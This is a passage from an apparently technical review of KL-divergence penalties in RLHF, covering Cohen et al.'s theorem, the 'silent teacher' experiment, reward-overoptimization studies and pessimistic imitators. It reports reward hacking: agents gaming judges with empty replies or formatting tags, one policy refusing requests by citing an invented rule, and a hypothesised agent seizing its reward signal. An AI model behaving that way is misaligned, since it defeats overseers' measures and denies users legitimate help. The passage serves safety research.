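The failures so far began with errors in the reward. The reference policy can also cause failures, because it only imitates the people whose behavior developers trust. Cohen and colleagues argue that an agent can stay close to an excellent imitation of these people and still do things that none of them would ever do. Their argument doesn't depend on heavy tails, since utility in their model always lies between 0 and 1. A peer-reviewed version of the paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025.

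### Close to the imitator, far from the person

Proposition 1 of the paper shows that KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, does not guarantee that two policies close to a third are close to each other. Suppose the trusted person never does some dangerous thing, the reference policy does it 0.5 percent of the time, and training leaves the reference policy unchanged. The trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is then zero, and the person's divergence from the reference policy is only 0.005 nats, but the trained policy's divergence from the person is infinite.

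If the person would do the dangerous thing once in a billion times, the policy's KL divergence from the person is finite but can still be large. A policy that does it half the time is 2.0 nats from the reference policy and 9.7 nats from the person.

Training on examples does little to close this gap. It reduces KL(trusted‖reference), which barely rises when the reference model has a rare habit that the person lacks, as with the inhuman text that worried Hubinger's group. Safety depends on KL(trained‖trusted), which developers can't compute because they don't know the person's exact probabilities.

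### What an imitator can't rule out

Even a very good imitator may give an inhuman action more probability than the person would. In a situation unlike any on record, it has too little evidence to predict the person's action confidently, so it has to spread its probability over many possibilities. Cohen's team formalizes this with an ideal Bayesian imitator, which averages the predictions of every hypothesis about how the person chooses actions, weighting each hypothesis by how well it has predicted the record so far.

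The hypotheses are computer programs. Before seeing any data, the imitator gives a program of L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. Each extra bit halves the weight, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Researchers call this scheme Solomonoff induction.

Suppose a person sends an empty message one time in a hundred, and the imitator has learned this almost perfectly. A second hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one until 2030, then predicts only empty messages. Describing the switch takes 20 extra bits, so this hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the ordinary one's weight. Data from before 2030 can't change that ratio, because both hypotheses predict it equally well.

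An agent starts sending only empty messages on the first day of 2030. The imitator updates after each message as if the person had sent it.

| Empty message | Probability the imitator gives it | KL cost (nats) | Cost measured against the person (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.0% | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2nd | 1.0% | 4.60 | 4.61 |
| 3rd | 1.9% | 3.94 | 4.61 |
| 4th | 49% | 0.71 | 4.61 |
| 5th | 99% | 0.01 | 4.61 |

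After three empty messages, the imitator gives the two hypotheses about equal weight. After five, it assigns nearly all its probability to the switch, and further silence adds almost nothing to the penalty. The total penalty never exceeds 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats. If the penalty were measured against the person instead, a thousand empty messages would add up to 4,605 nats.

A fixed penalty has the same weakness. Suppose each empty message earns 0.1 points more than an ordinary one, and β is 0.1. A penalty measured against the person would subtract 0.46 points per empty message, so constant silence would always lower the score. A penalty measured against the imitator would subtract only 1.4 points in total, so constant silence would raise the score after 14 messages.

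### The price of a reward-seeking policy

Theorem 1 replaces the empty messages with something more worrying, a policy that pursues reward almost as well as possible. Take any computable utility function and any event E that has never happened before. Once E happens, there is a policy whose expected utility comes as close as you like to the maximum, and whose KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life is at most Δ · ln 2 nats, where

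Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ) + d

K stands for the length in bits of the shortest program that computes something. The first two terms are for the utility function and for recognizing the event. In the third, v is the expected utility that the policy must exceed and ξ is the probability that the Bayesian model gave to the history so far. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure. (The paper prints a looser bound, but its proof gives this one.)

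The proof follows the same route as the example:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy with expected utility above v and then follows it.
2. For every program on the imitator's list, make an altered copy that runs the original until E happens and the search program afterwards. The copy is at most Δ bits longer, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight.
3. Until E happens, each copy makes the same predictions as its original, so the data can't change their relative weights. When E happens, the copies together still hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total.
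4. From then on, the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it. The logarithm of the ratio is never more than Δ · ln 2, so its average can't be either.

The last step relies on the property that makes the imitator accurate. The imitator is a weighted average of hypotheses, so the probability it gives a sequence is at least the probability any one hypothesis gives it, multiplied by that hypothesis's weight. Because one hypothesis describes the person correctly, this bound keeps the person's divergence from the imitator small. It also keeps the divergence small for every simple impostor that the data haven't yet exposed.

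The KL divergence this requires doesn't depend on how long the agent goes on acting. And because KL divergence is summed over time, an agent that copies the imitator until E happens still has its whole KL budget at that point.

High utility is dangerous only if the utility function is wrong in a way that gives harmful behavior a high score. Cohen's team considers an agent whose utility is the sum of its rewards, a function that takes very little code to describe. They think it fairly plausible that such an agent could keep its reward near the maximum permanently only by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. If so, a safe KL budget has to be small enough to keep the agent from reaching near-maximal reward.

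The theorem doesn't specify the size of that budget. Ten nats are enough for about 14 bits of program, and 20 nats for about 29. A hundred characters of ordinary code take up 800 bits, or 555 nats, and a program that searches for good policies would probably be longer. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a budget of 10 or 20 nats is unsafe, but such a budget could still be unsafe because there may be ways to reach high reward that use fewer nats. The bound matters more for agents that work for a long time. An agent that was allowed 10 nats per task and could save them up over 1,000 tasks would have enough for a program of about 1,800 bytes.

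### Why more data barely helps

The number of human actions on record doesn't appear in the bound, so a larger record of human behavior doesn't by itself make a larger budget safe. More data helps only because an event can be unprecedented just once. As simple events happen, they stop being unprecedented, and the agent has to wait for a new event that takes longer to describe.

Proposition 2 concerns how slowly this happens, and its proof uses a simple event, the arrival of a particular time step. Powers of two are easy to describe, so after a million steps an agent can wait for step 2²⁰, and after a trillion, for step 2⁴⁰. Writing 40 instead of 20 takes roughly one more bit, so with a million times more data, the switch requires only about 0.7 more nats. If the agent can wait as long as it likes, the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function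 that tends to infinity.

That last result exaggerates the practical problem, because an agent with a short life can't wait for an event that is astronomically far off. But the powers of two are enough to show the problem, since the agent never has to wait longer for the next one than it has already been running. Cohen's team also points to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions however large their datasets are.

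### The silent teacher

Cohen's team tested whether anything like this happens in a real language model, using an openly available version of Mixtral-8x7B trained only to predict text. Mixtral wrote the student's side of a conversation, and the agent wrote the teacher's side. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on how positive a small sentiment classifier scored the reply. A conversation ended at 256 tokens. The reference policy was Mixtral, and the agent was a single trained layer that adjusted Mixtral's probabilities for the next token.

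The team first tried a constant penalty per token and couldn't find a setting that worked. Once the agent discovered a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty became too small to matter. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. So they built a policy that couldn't exceed a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation. One of its outputs set the share of the remaining budget to spend on the next token. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

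The agents learned to send empty replies. When the teacher said nothing, the student tended to say nothing back, and the classifier scored each empty reply at a neutral 0.5. Empty replies use few tokens, which leaves room for more exchanges. Ten silent exchanges score 5 points in total, while three delighted replies score at most 3.

With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used most of the nats it needed for silence in the first few replies, as in the table above, and then stayed silent using almost no more. It also used part of the budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which left room for more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent didn't have enough to change the spacing or guarantee silence, but it still used nearly its whole budget to make silence more likely.

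Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts:

| Pair | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy and 20-nat agent | reference, 88.7% | reference, 96.0% |
| Reference policy and 10-nat agent | reference, 84.7% | reference, 71.0% |
| 10-nat agent and 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

GPT-3.5-turbo was only a modestly capable judge even then, but few people would dispute that a teacher who ignores a student is worse than one who answers.

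The experiment is less convincing about the gap between the reference policy and the people it imitates. Cohen's team doubts that even one in 22,000 training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." Making a pattern that rare certain would take more than 10 nats, measured against the real source of the data, so the team guesses that the 10-nat agent is more than 10 nats from that source.

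But the 10-nat agent only partly succeeded in staying silent. If one conversation in 22,000 followed the pattern and the agent raised that to one in two, the KL divergence would be only 4.3 nats. The 20-nat agent was silent more reliably, but for the same argument to work at 20 nats, the pattern would have to be rarer than one in 485 million. Web text contains blank worksheets and broken transcripts, so the pattern may not be that rare. The gap is plausible here, but nobody has measured it.

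### Total drift and drift per token

Cohen's team then retrained the agents on 512-token conversations with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before for the 10-nat agents and more frequent for the 20-nat agents, even though someone watching the per-token figure would expect the longer conversations to look more like the reference policy's.

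Once an agent has used the KL divergence needed to make the switch, a longer conversation only gives it more tokens afterward. An agent allowed 20 nats over 512 tokens has the same average as one allowed 10 nats over 256 tokens, about 0.04 nats per token, but only the first can make a switch that takes more than 10 nats. Cohen's team therefore advises developers to think about total KL divergence rather than divergence per token.

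This advice is easy to apply to a chatbot that answers one question and stops. For an agent that works for weeks, the relevant total covers everything the agent does while the earlier history is still in the reference policy's context.

### How far the evidence goes

Cohen's team says the experiment didn't confirm the whole argument. Theorem 1 depends on near-optimal policies being simple because a short program can search for them. Silence was probably close to the best policy for this reward, but it is simple just because there is nothing to say. The team also says that Mixtral and its reinforcement learning were too weak to show the predicted failure exactly, and that the result was bad but not catastrophic.

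The experiment does support the claim that an agent can take a one-time penalty to redirect an imitative model toward a simple behavior. Cohen's team thinks this helps explain the overoptimization that Gao's team measured. It may, but Cohen's team didn't test it against alternatives such as heavy-tailed errors or errors that depend on quality.

A single task can't show how common the problem is. Nobody would want an agent to maximize the sentiment score used as the reward, and that score happened to favor an unusually simple behavior. Ten and 20 nats are also large budgets, since in the earlier calculations 20 nats could raise the probability of a one-in-a-billion event to 97 percent. Some of the damage might therefore have occurred even if the reference policy had imitated human teachers perfectly.

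Mixtral is also a weak model by current standards. A better one might predict that teachers don't go silent, which would greatly increase the penalty for the first empty replies. Theorem 1 gives some reason to doubt that better prediction would solve the problem, since its imitator is already ideal. But the theorem concerns behavior after unprecedented events, and a student's ordinary remark isn't one. Repeating the experiment with stronger reference policies would help settle this.

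The most basic objection is that no language model performs Solomonoff induction. Cohen's team agrees that the algorithm is unrealistic, but they treat it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning. They think a failure in this model should make people wary of systems that reason more and more carefully. They also cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who has argued that neural networks generalize well because they approximate Solomonoff induction's preference for short programs. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) cites three more recent studies as evidence that large neural networks are biased toward simplicity.

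Besides a bias toward simplicity, the theorem requires an imitator that keeps some probability on every simple hypothesis that fits the data, and a trained network might give some of them almost none. The falling penalty for silence suggests that Mixtral updates its predictions when a conversation becomes unusual, but a model that merely tends to repeat recent patterns would show the same decline.

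It is also unclear how training would produce the policy in Theorem 1. An ideal planner could find it by thinking ahead, but ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a policy according to rewards from past episodes. Misbehaving only after some unprecedented event would earn nothing extra in those episodes, so training wouldn't favor it. The theorem applies better to systems that plan over long periods or keep learning while they work. The silent teacher needed neither ability, because its behavior already earned reward in ordinary conversations.

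### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen's team proposes changing the reference policy and keeping the KL limit. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already designed a suitable imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It ranks its hypotheses about the person by current weight and shortlists each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any shortlisted hypothesis gives it. When the shortlisted hypotheses disagree, these probabilities add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person to choose the action.

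In the empty-message example, an α below one in a million puts both hypotheses on the shortlist. When 2030 arrives, the imitator assigns an empty message the lower of the two hypotheses' probabilities, 1 percent and 100 percent, and assigns every other message zero. It asks for help the remaining 99 percent of the time. The switch hypothesis drops out as soon as the person writes an ordinary message. Until then, an agent that always sends empty messages incurs a penalty of at least 4.6 nats for each one, just as it would if the penalty measured its distance from the person.

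The general guarantee has a one-line proof. If the true description of the person is on the shortlist, the lowest probability on the shortlist can't be higher than the true one. Every log-ratio measured against this imitator is then at least as large as the log-ratio measured against the person, so

KL(trained‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(trained‖trusted)

An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is therefore within 10 nats of the person. The true description stays on the shortlist forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the weight it had before any data came in. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that probability is at least 99.9 percent.

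KL budgets still have the weakness described earlier, even when the reference model imitates the person perfectly. If the person would cause some disaster once in a billion episodes, a budget of 10 nats still lets the trained AI cause it with a probability of 52 percent. The guarantee is strongest for actions the person would never take, because the imitator also gives them zero probability, and no finite budget then allows them. Cohen's team describes the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

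The imitator asks for help less and less often. If θ is the chance of asking at a given step, the sum of θ³ over all steps has a finite expected value. But the imitator may never stop asking. A chance of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition, and the imitator would still ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and keep asking indefinitely.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* includes a small simulation of a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The imitator considers about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses, and clients quit if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, no client quit, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, or roughly once every 25 recommendations.

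The proven limits are far weaker than this performance. With the simulation's numbers and equal starting weights for the hypotheses, the bound on the sum of θ³ is about 10⁵⁰. A companion theorem covers the case where the imitator takes over and hands back to the person only the choices it is unsure about. Under that theorem, events that are very unlikely when the person makes every choice stay unlikely. With the same numbers, the theorem gives a useful bound only for events that the person has less than an e^(−10¹⁶) chance of causing. The 2021 paper calls the dependence on α unfortunate and leaves open whether a better bound exists.

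Both guarantees also require one of the hypotheses to describe the person exactly, which the paper acknowledges is often unrealistic. Developers also have to choose α without knowing w. If they set α too high, the shortlist may exclude the correct hypothesis, and if they set α too low, the imitator asks for help more often.

The biggest obstacle is that nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for a system as large as a language model, so Cohen's team couldn't test the remedy in their experiment. They suggest that several separately trained models could stand in for the shortlist, but they are reluctant to rely on this where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the relevant possibilities. If all the models share a blind spot, their agreement is only weak evidence that they are right.

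Performance would suffer too. People may want an AI to reach an ordinary goal, such as curing a disease, by steps that no person would think of. A limit on how far the AI can depart from what people might do penalizes those steps. Cohen's team accepts this and claims only that their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance."

Ebtekar and Cohen later tried to keep the caution without tying the agent so closely to human behavior. Their agent is designed to treat hugely negative rewards as possible, although actual rewards always lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore has little to gain from trying anything new and, by its own estimate, much to lose. Whenever its expected reward falls below a set level, a trusted mentor chooses the next action. Mentors also take over at random, with a probability that falls to 1 percent per step after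 a million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually performs about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that events with a sufficiently simple description happen for the first time only while a mentor is in control. The reward-seeker in Theorem 1 waits for a simple event that has never happened before, so this second result addresses the same danger without a KL limit. But the agent is a variant of AIXI, an idealized mathematical model of a reward-seeking agent that no computer can run.

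## What experiments show about reward errors and drift

Whether heavy-tailed errors threaten real training depends on the rewards developers use and the policies that training produces. Researchers have therefore measured the distribution of reward models' scores, and have trained policies on flawed rewards to see how true utility changes as the policies drift from the reference model.

### The tails of two reward models

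Kwa and colleagues examined two openly available reward models, a small one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B and a medium-sized one called Starling 7B-alpha. Both scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. Starling also scored 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by Llama 7B-chat, an ordinary chat model. The Llama results matter more because nobody would use a reference policy that picks tokens at random.

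The team compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and also used the Hill estimator, which takes the highest scores in a sample, divides each by the lowest of them, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result settles near 1/3 for the power law 1/x³ and near 1/5 for 1/x⁵. For a light-tailed distribution, it keeps shrinking as the cutoff for the highest scores rises.

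The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores for Llama's text, though there the Hill estimates never stabilized. Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, and their Hill estimates fluctuated around 0.20 at the high end. That could mean a power law of about 1/x⁵ or a light tail. Adding a constant to every score also changes the estimate but makes no difference to training, so a single estimate means little.

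Because random samples rarely reach the extreme tail, the team also ran an automated search for text that Starling would score highly. The best text it found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's ordinary output. But the natural logarithm of its probability under Llama was −1,339.70. For a policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time and otherwise wrote as Llama does,

KL ≈ 0.01 · (ln 0.01 + 1,339.70) ≈ 13.35 nats

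gain in mean score = 0.01 · (2.2377 − 0.3329) ≈ 0.019 points

Kwa and colleagues give the gain as 0.0257, which would be correct if Llama's average were −0.33 instead of 0.33. The gain is tiny either way. If the scores were normally distributed, a policy could raise the mean by 5.2 standard deviations with the same 13.35 nats.

The text averaged about 10 nats of surprise per token, almost as much as tokens drawn at random from Llama's vocabulary of 32,000. By the earlier rule of thumb, it would start to dominate the tilted distribution only if β were below about 0.0014. A KL penalty of ordinary strength would easily prevent this.

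### What light-tailed scores leave open

These tests measured the tail of the proxy reward U, but the theorems about true utility also depend on the error X. A light-tailed U is some evidence that X is light-tailed too, but a disastrous plan that looks convincing can have an ordinary score and an enormous error, as in the earlier example.

Sampling can also miss rare, badly overrated responses. A sample of 16,000 responses would have only a 1.6 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million response like the false sentence. The search reduces this worry, but it covered only a tiny part of the possible text, and Kwa's team doesn't rule out that a stronger search would find heavy-tailed rewards.

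Estimates of tail shape are easy to get wrong even with large samples. Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, estimated the tail index of toxicity scores for text from four language models, using 30,000 prompts for each. The index is 1/3 for the power law 1/x³ and zero for an exponential tail. Fitting the top 5 percent of the scores gave an index between 0.91 and 1.21. An index of 1 or more implies an infinite mean, which is impossible for these scores because they are probabilities between 0 and 1. When Zhou converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper or lower limit, and refitted the top 1 percent, the index fell to between −0.18 and zero.

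Adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 in a pilot with 2,000 prompts, but the difference shrank to 0.009 with 30,000 prompts. Zhou notes that Kwa's team didn't check whether their estimates stayed stable as the threshold changed, at least not by fitting a standard tail distribution.

Zhou's scores measured toxicity and were not used as training rewards, but the change of scale matters for training too. A judge's probability can't have a heavy tail, but the logit computed from it can, so the tail that matters is that of the number used in the training objective. A tail index near zero doesn't prove that the tail is light. The index of the tail exp(−√x) also approaches zero as x grows, yet that tail is heavy enough for Theorem 1 to apply.

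Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as often looking light-tailed on prompts similar to their training data, so the researchers had to add heavy tails artificially to study them. They think extreme scores are more plausible when prompts are unfamiliar or a reward model is badly calibrated. The tail may also differ between prompts. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) proposes estimating a separate tail index for each prompt from a batch of candidate responses, although a small batch contains few extreme scores for the estimate.

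The models Kwa's team tested are also small and old by current standards. They scored short passages of text, whereas developers now also use rewards from rule-based checks, language models acting as judges, and long tasks in which an agent takes many actions. Neither Kwa's tests nor Zhou's cover rewards from such long tasks, and Kwa's team warns that future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors.

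A judge that gives marks from 0 to 9 can't produce a heavy-tailed score. But as with any bounded reward, the limit offers little protection when β is small. For example, at β = 0.1, a nine-point difference multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e⁹⁰.

### A large reward model in place of people

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured the effect of drift. Human ratings were too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its score, the gold score, as the true utility. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the team used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the gold score.

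As the policy drifted, the proxy reward kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. The team fitted formulas to the gold score, with d standing for the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. If utility and error were independent and normal, the gain would be proportional to √KL, so b would be zero. Larger proxy models had smaller values of b, so their gold scores declined less under optimization.

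The gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. It returns to its starting value at d = a/b and d = exp(a/b), respectively. The divergence in nats at that point is four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and e² (about 7.4) times for reinforcement learning. A reinforcement-learning run whose gold score peaked at 20 nats would therefore be back at its starting score at about 148 nats.

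Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted new results up to about 10 nats. The reinforcement-learning formula is less secure because its slope is infinite at zero divergence. The team also compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but both peaked at almost the same divergence.

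The curve also appears in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies Gao's reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train directly on preference pairs, like the one Rafailov's team proposed. The paper used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score, and the formula fitted well, with about half the error of a quadratic in KL.

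### A penalty that worked like early stopping

Gao's team ran most of their reinforcement learning with no KL penalty. When they added penalties of different strengths, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had drifted from the reference model. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, but stopping an unpenalized run at the same divergence would have given the same score.

The extra proxy reward that penalized policies earned at each divergence probably came from errors in the proxy reward, as the penalty brought the policies closer to the tilted distribution. The penalty therefore made the policies better at their training objective but no more useful.

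Early stopping is still useful if developers stop near the peak. But the proxy reward keeps rising past the peak, so developers need another measure of quality to find it. The same problem applies to a penalty, because the proxy reward doesn't show which β will keep the policy near the peak.

Gao's team warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to their training settings. They used PPO, which limits each update and so slows drift from the reference policy even without an explicit penalty. An algorithm without that limit might benefit more from the penalty.

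### Why true scores fell

Heavy-tailed errors would explain why gold scores fell, but Kwa's team found little sign of them in the reward models it tested. The team therefore suggests that the cause is errors that depend on quality.

Gao's team attributes the reward model's errors mostly to responses unlike those in its training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to reward length and keep doing so after extra length stops helping. Training then pushes the policy toward responses where the errors are larger.

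*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) shows how this can happen when all the scores are normally distributed. Correct answers have a higher average score than wrong ones, but the scores of wrong answers are more spread out. Mild selection favors correct answers, while strict selection favors the wrong answers at the top of the wider distribution. With means μ and standard deviations σ, and subscripts c for correct and w for wrong, the highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

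n = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

If correct answers score one point higher on average, and the standard deviations are 1 for correct answers and 1.25 for wrong ones, the best wrong answer is expected to score as high as the best correct one at about 3,000 samples. If the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5, this happens at about seven samples.

A KL penalty gives the same pattern. For normal scores, the tilt multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

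exp( (μ_c − μ_w)/β − (σ_w² − σ_c²)/(2β²) )

In the example with standard deviations of 1 and 1.25, suppose half of the reference policy's answers are correct. As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, but the share of correct answers rises to 71 percent at β = 0.56, then falls to 50 percent at β = 0.28 and about one in 74 million at β = 0.1.

Normal errors do no such damage when they are independent of quality. Synthetic best-of-n tests in *Whether or Where?* (2026) found this, as did earlier tests by Kwa's team. The 2026 tests also used errors from a Student's t-distribution, which has heavy power-law tails. These errors clearly lowered quality within 512 samples when the distribution had six or fewer degrees of freedom. With 30 degrees of freedom, there was no downturn in that range, although the theory predicts one with more samples.

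An experiment with a gold model could separate the two explanations. Researchers could put the gold and proxy scores on the same scale, subtract the gold score from the proxy score, and examine the error directly. Kwa's team couldn't do this because they had only proxy scores for the models they tested.

### Newer experiments that vary the penalty

Two experiments from 2026 give quite different impressions of the penalty. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated Gao's design with newer models. They used the language model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to predict its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three chat models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to get high scores from the smaller judges.

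When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, most policies eventually got near-maximum scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. A KL penalty didn't prevent it either, and runs with β values up to 0.1 all ended in similar exploitation of the judge.

Part of the reason may be how their training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scales rewards. It generates several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score and divides the result by their standard deviation. The penalty isn't divided in this way, so its size in marks is β times that standard deviation for each nat of divergence. If eight responses have a standard deviation of half a mark, β = 0.1 subtracts only 0.05 marks per nat. A value of β that works with one method can therefore be much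 weaker with another.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found larger benefits. They trained Qwen 2.5 models of several sizes without a penalty and with a KL penalty of tuned strength. For instruction following, GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences used to train the reward model and later judged how often the policy's answers beat reference answers. For grade-school math, true utility was the share of correct answers on a test set. The math reward came either from a fixed rule that checked the answer and its format, or from a small language model that was given the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5.

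| Task and reward | Model size | Reference policy | Trained without penalty | Trained with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions, reward model | 0.5B | 12.8% | 12.8% | 16.9% |
| Instructions, reward model | 1.5B | 20.6% | 21.7% | 27.6% |
| Instructions, reward model | 3B | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% |
| Math, judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Math, judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |
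| Math, fixed rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Math, fixed rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |

When the 1.5B model was trained with the judge, its accuracy fell from 37.5 to 1.9 percent without a penalty and rose to 55.5 percent with one. In unpenalized runs, the smaller model added excessive brackets and made-up formatting tags that fooled the judge. The judge's scores were capped at 5, so heavy-tailed scores can't explain the collapse. Errors independent of quality can't explain it either, at least if training came close to the optimal policy, because such errors can't push true utility below its starting point. The 1.5B result seems to come from one run with the penalty and one without, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

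The penalty didn't make up for a poor reward. With the same 1.5B model and a penalty, rewards from the fixed rule led to 72.4 percent accuracy, 17 points more than rewards from the judge.

The results on instructions seem to conflict with the idea that the penalty only works like early stopping. Ackermann's team stopped every run early based on its win rate during training, and the penalized policies still did better by 4 to 9 points. These results don't directly contradict those of Gao's team, who compared policies at equal divergence. An unpenalized run might also have had a better stopping point that the rule missed. The algorithms differed too. Ackermann's team made only one update per batch of responses, so their training lacked the limit on each update that may have protected Gao's unpenalized runs.

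In another experiment, Ackermann's team trained Pythia 1B to summarize Reddit posts, with a separate reward model as the gold standard. The best fixed penalty raised the win rate from 17.8 to 62.2 percent, but no value of β did as well as periodically replacing the reference policy with the current one. On the same task, *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found that a larger β kept the policy closer to the reference policy but reduced exploration. The paper attributes this to the penalty discouraging all changes equally, whether or not the reward model scores them reliably. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), the gold reward under a KL penalty rose consistently only while the policy was close to the initial one.

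The KL penalty seems least useful when the policy can reach loopholes in the reward through ordinary behavior. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) trained models in simulated systems of rules, where a policy could gain points by following the letter of the rules while violating their purpose. Adding a KL penalty changed the results only marginally. This fits the theory, because a policy can exploit a loophole with little KL divergence if the reference policy already finds it fairly often.

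Most of these comparisons come from papers that propose a rival method, so their authors had an interest in showing the penalty's limits. The penalty's large benefit in Ackermann's judge experiment is more convincing because the team was arguing for replacing it. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) also write in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* that KL penalties can reduce reward hacking effectively, though they think the penalties restrict the policy too much.

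Gold scores can also mislead. When Liu's team used judges that reasoned before giving a mark, the policies earned high marks from the gold judge too. One policy had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented rule that forbade it, and then praise its own refusal. It did this consistently in the 100 outputs the team inspected. With the same strategy, it scored 89.6 percent in creative writing on a widely used benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, above several much stronger models. These policies had no KL penalty by default, so they aren't evidence against one. But they show that a policy's gold score can rise without the policy becoming more useful, which also limits what Gao's curves can establish about human preferences.

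### When the reference policy is weak

Keeping a policy close to a poor starting point can do more harm than good. In Ackermann's experiments with the fixed rule, the 0.5B model started at 3 percent accuracy, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered its final accuracy from 52.1 to 44.2 percent. The 1.5B model started at 37.5 percent, and the penalty lowered its final accuracy by only half a percentage point. The smaller model's low starting score may partly reflect the required answer format, but the penalty also discourages learning a format.

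The KL formula would predict roughly this difference. If every problem were equally hard, raising accuracy from 3 to 52.1 percent would take at least 1.15 nats per problem, while raising it from 37.5 to 72.9 percent would take only 0.26. The weaker model therefore had to drift more than four times as far. The rule also produced few errors for the penalty to protect against.

With a better reference policy and an accurate reward, a small penalty makes little difference. *AGPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math problems with checkable answers. On a standard math test, accuracy was 77.2 percent with no penalty, 76.8 percent at β = 0.0005 and 76.3 percent at β = 0.001. Both values of β are much smaller than those Ziegler's team used, so the experiment doesn't show how much a strong penalty would have lowered accuracy. Without a penalty, performance declined noticeably when training went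 on for hundreds of updates.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, note that a KL penalty can produce a good policy from a flawed reward when the reference policy already performs well enough. They study tasks where the reference policy is too weak for this, and use it to help find errors in the reward. People compare its behavior with that of an agent trained on the flawed reward, and the method uses these comparisons to correct the reward.

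## Other ways to limit drift or bound the reward

A KL limit controls the average error only if the error is light-tailed. Researchers have proposed several other limits on drift, and each needs a different assumption about the error. Developers can also bound the reward itself, or limit the situations an agent reaches instead of the actions it takes.

### Four limits compared

Suppose a developer wants to allow a modest amount of selection, such as keeping the better-scoring half of the reference policy's responses. Each remaining response becomes twice as likely, so no response's probability more than doubles. The new policy has a KL divergence of 0.69 nats from the reference policy, a total variation distance of 0.5 and a chi-squared divergence of 1 (formula below).

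A limit at any one of these values would allow the intended selection, but the limits differ in what else they allow. The table gives the worst case under each limit for a one-in-a-billion event, a normal error with a standard deviation of 1, and the power-law error 1/x³.

| Limit | What the error must satisfy | Highest chance of the event | Largest rise in average normal error | Largest rise in average power-law error |
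|---|---|---|---|---|
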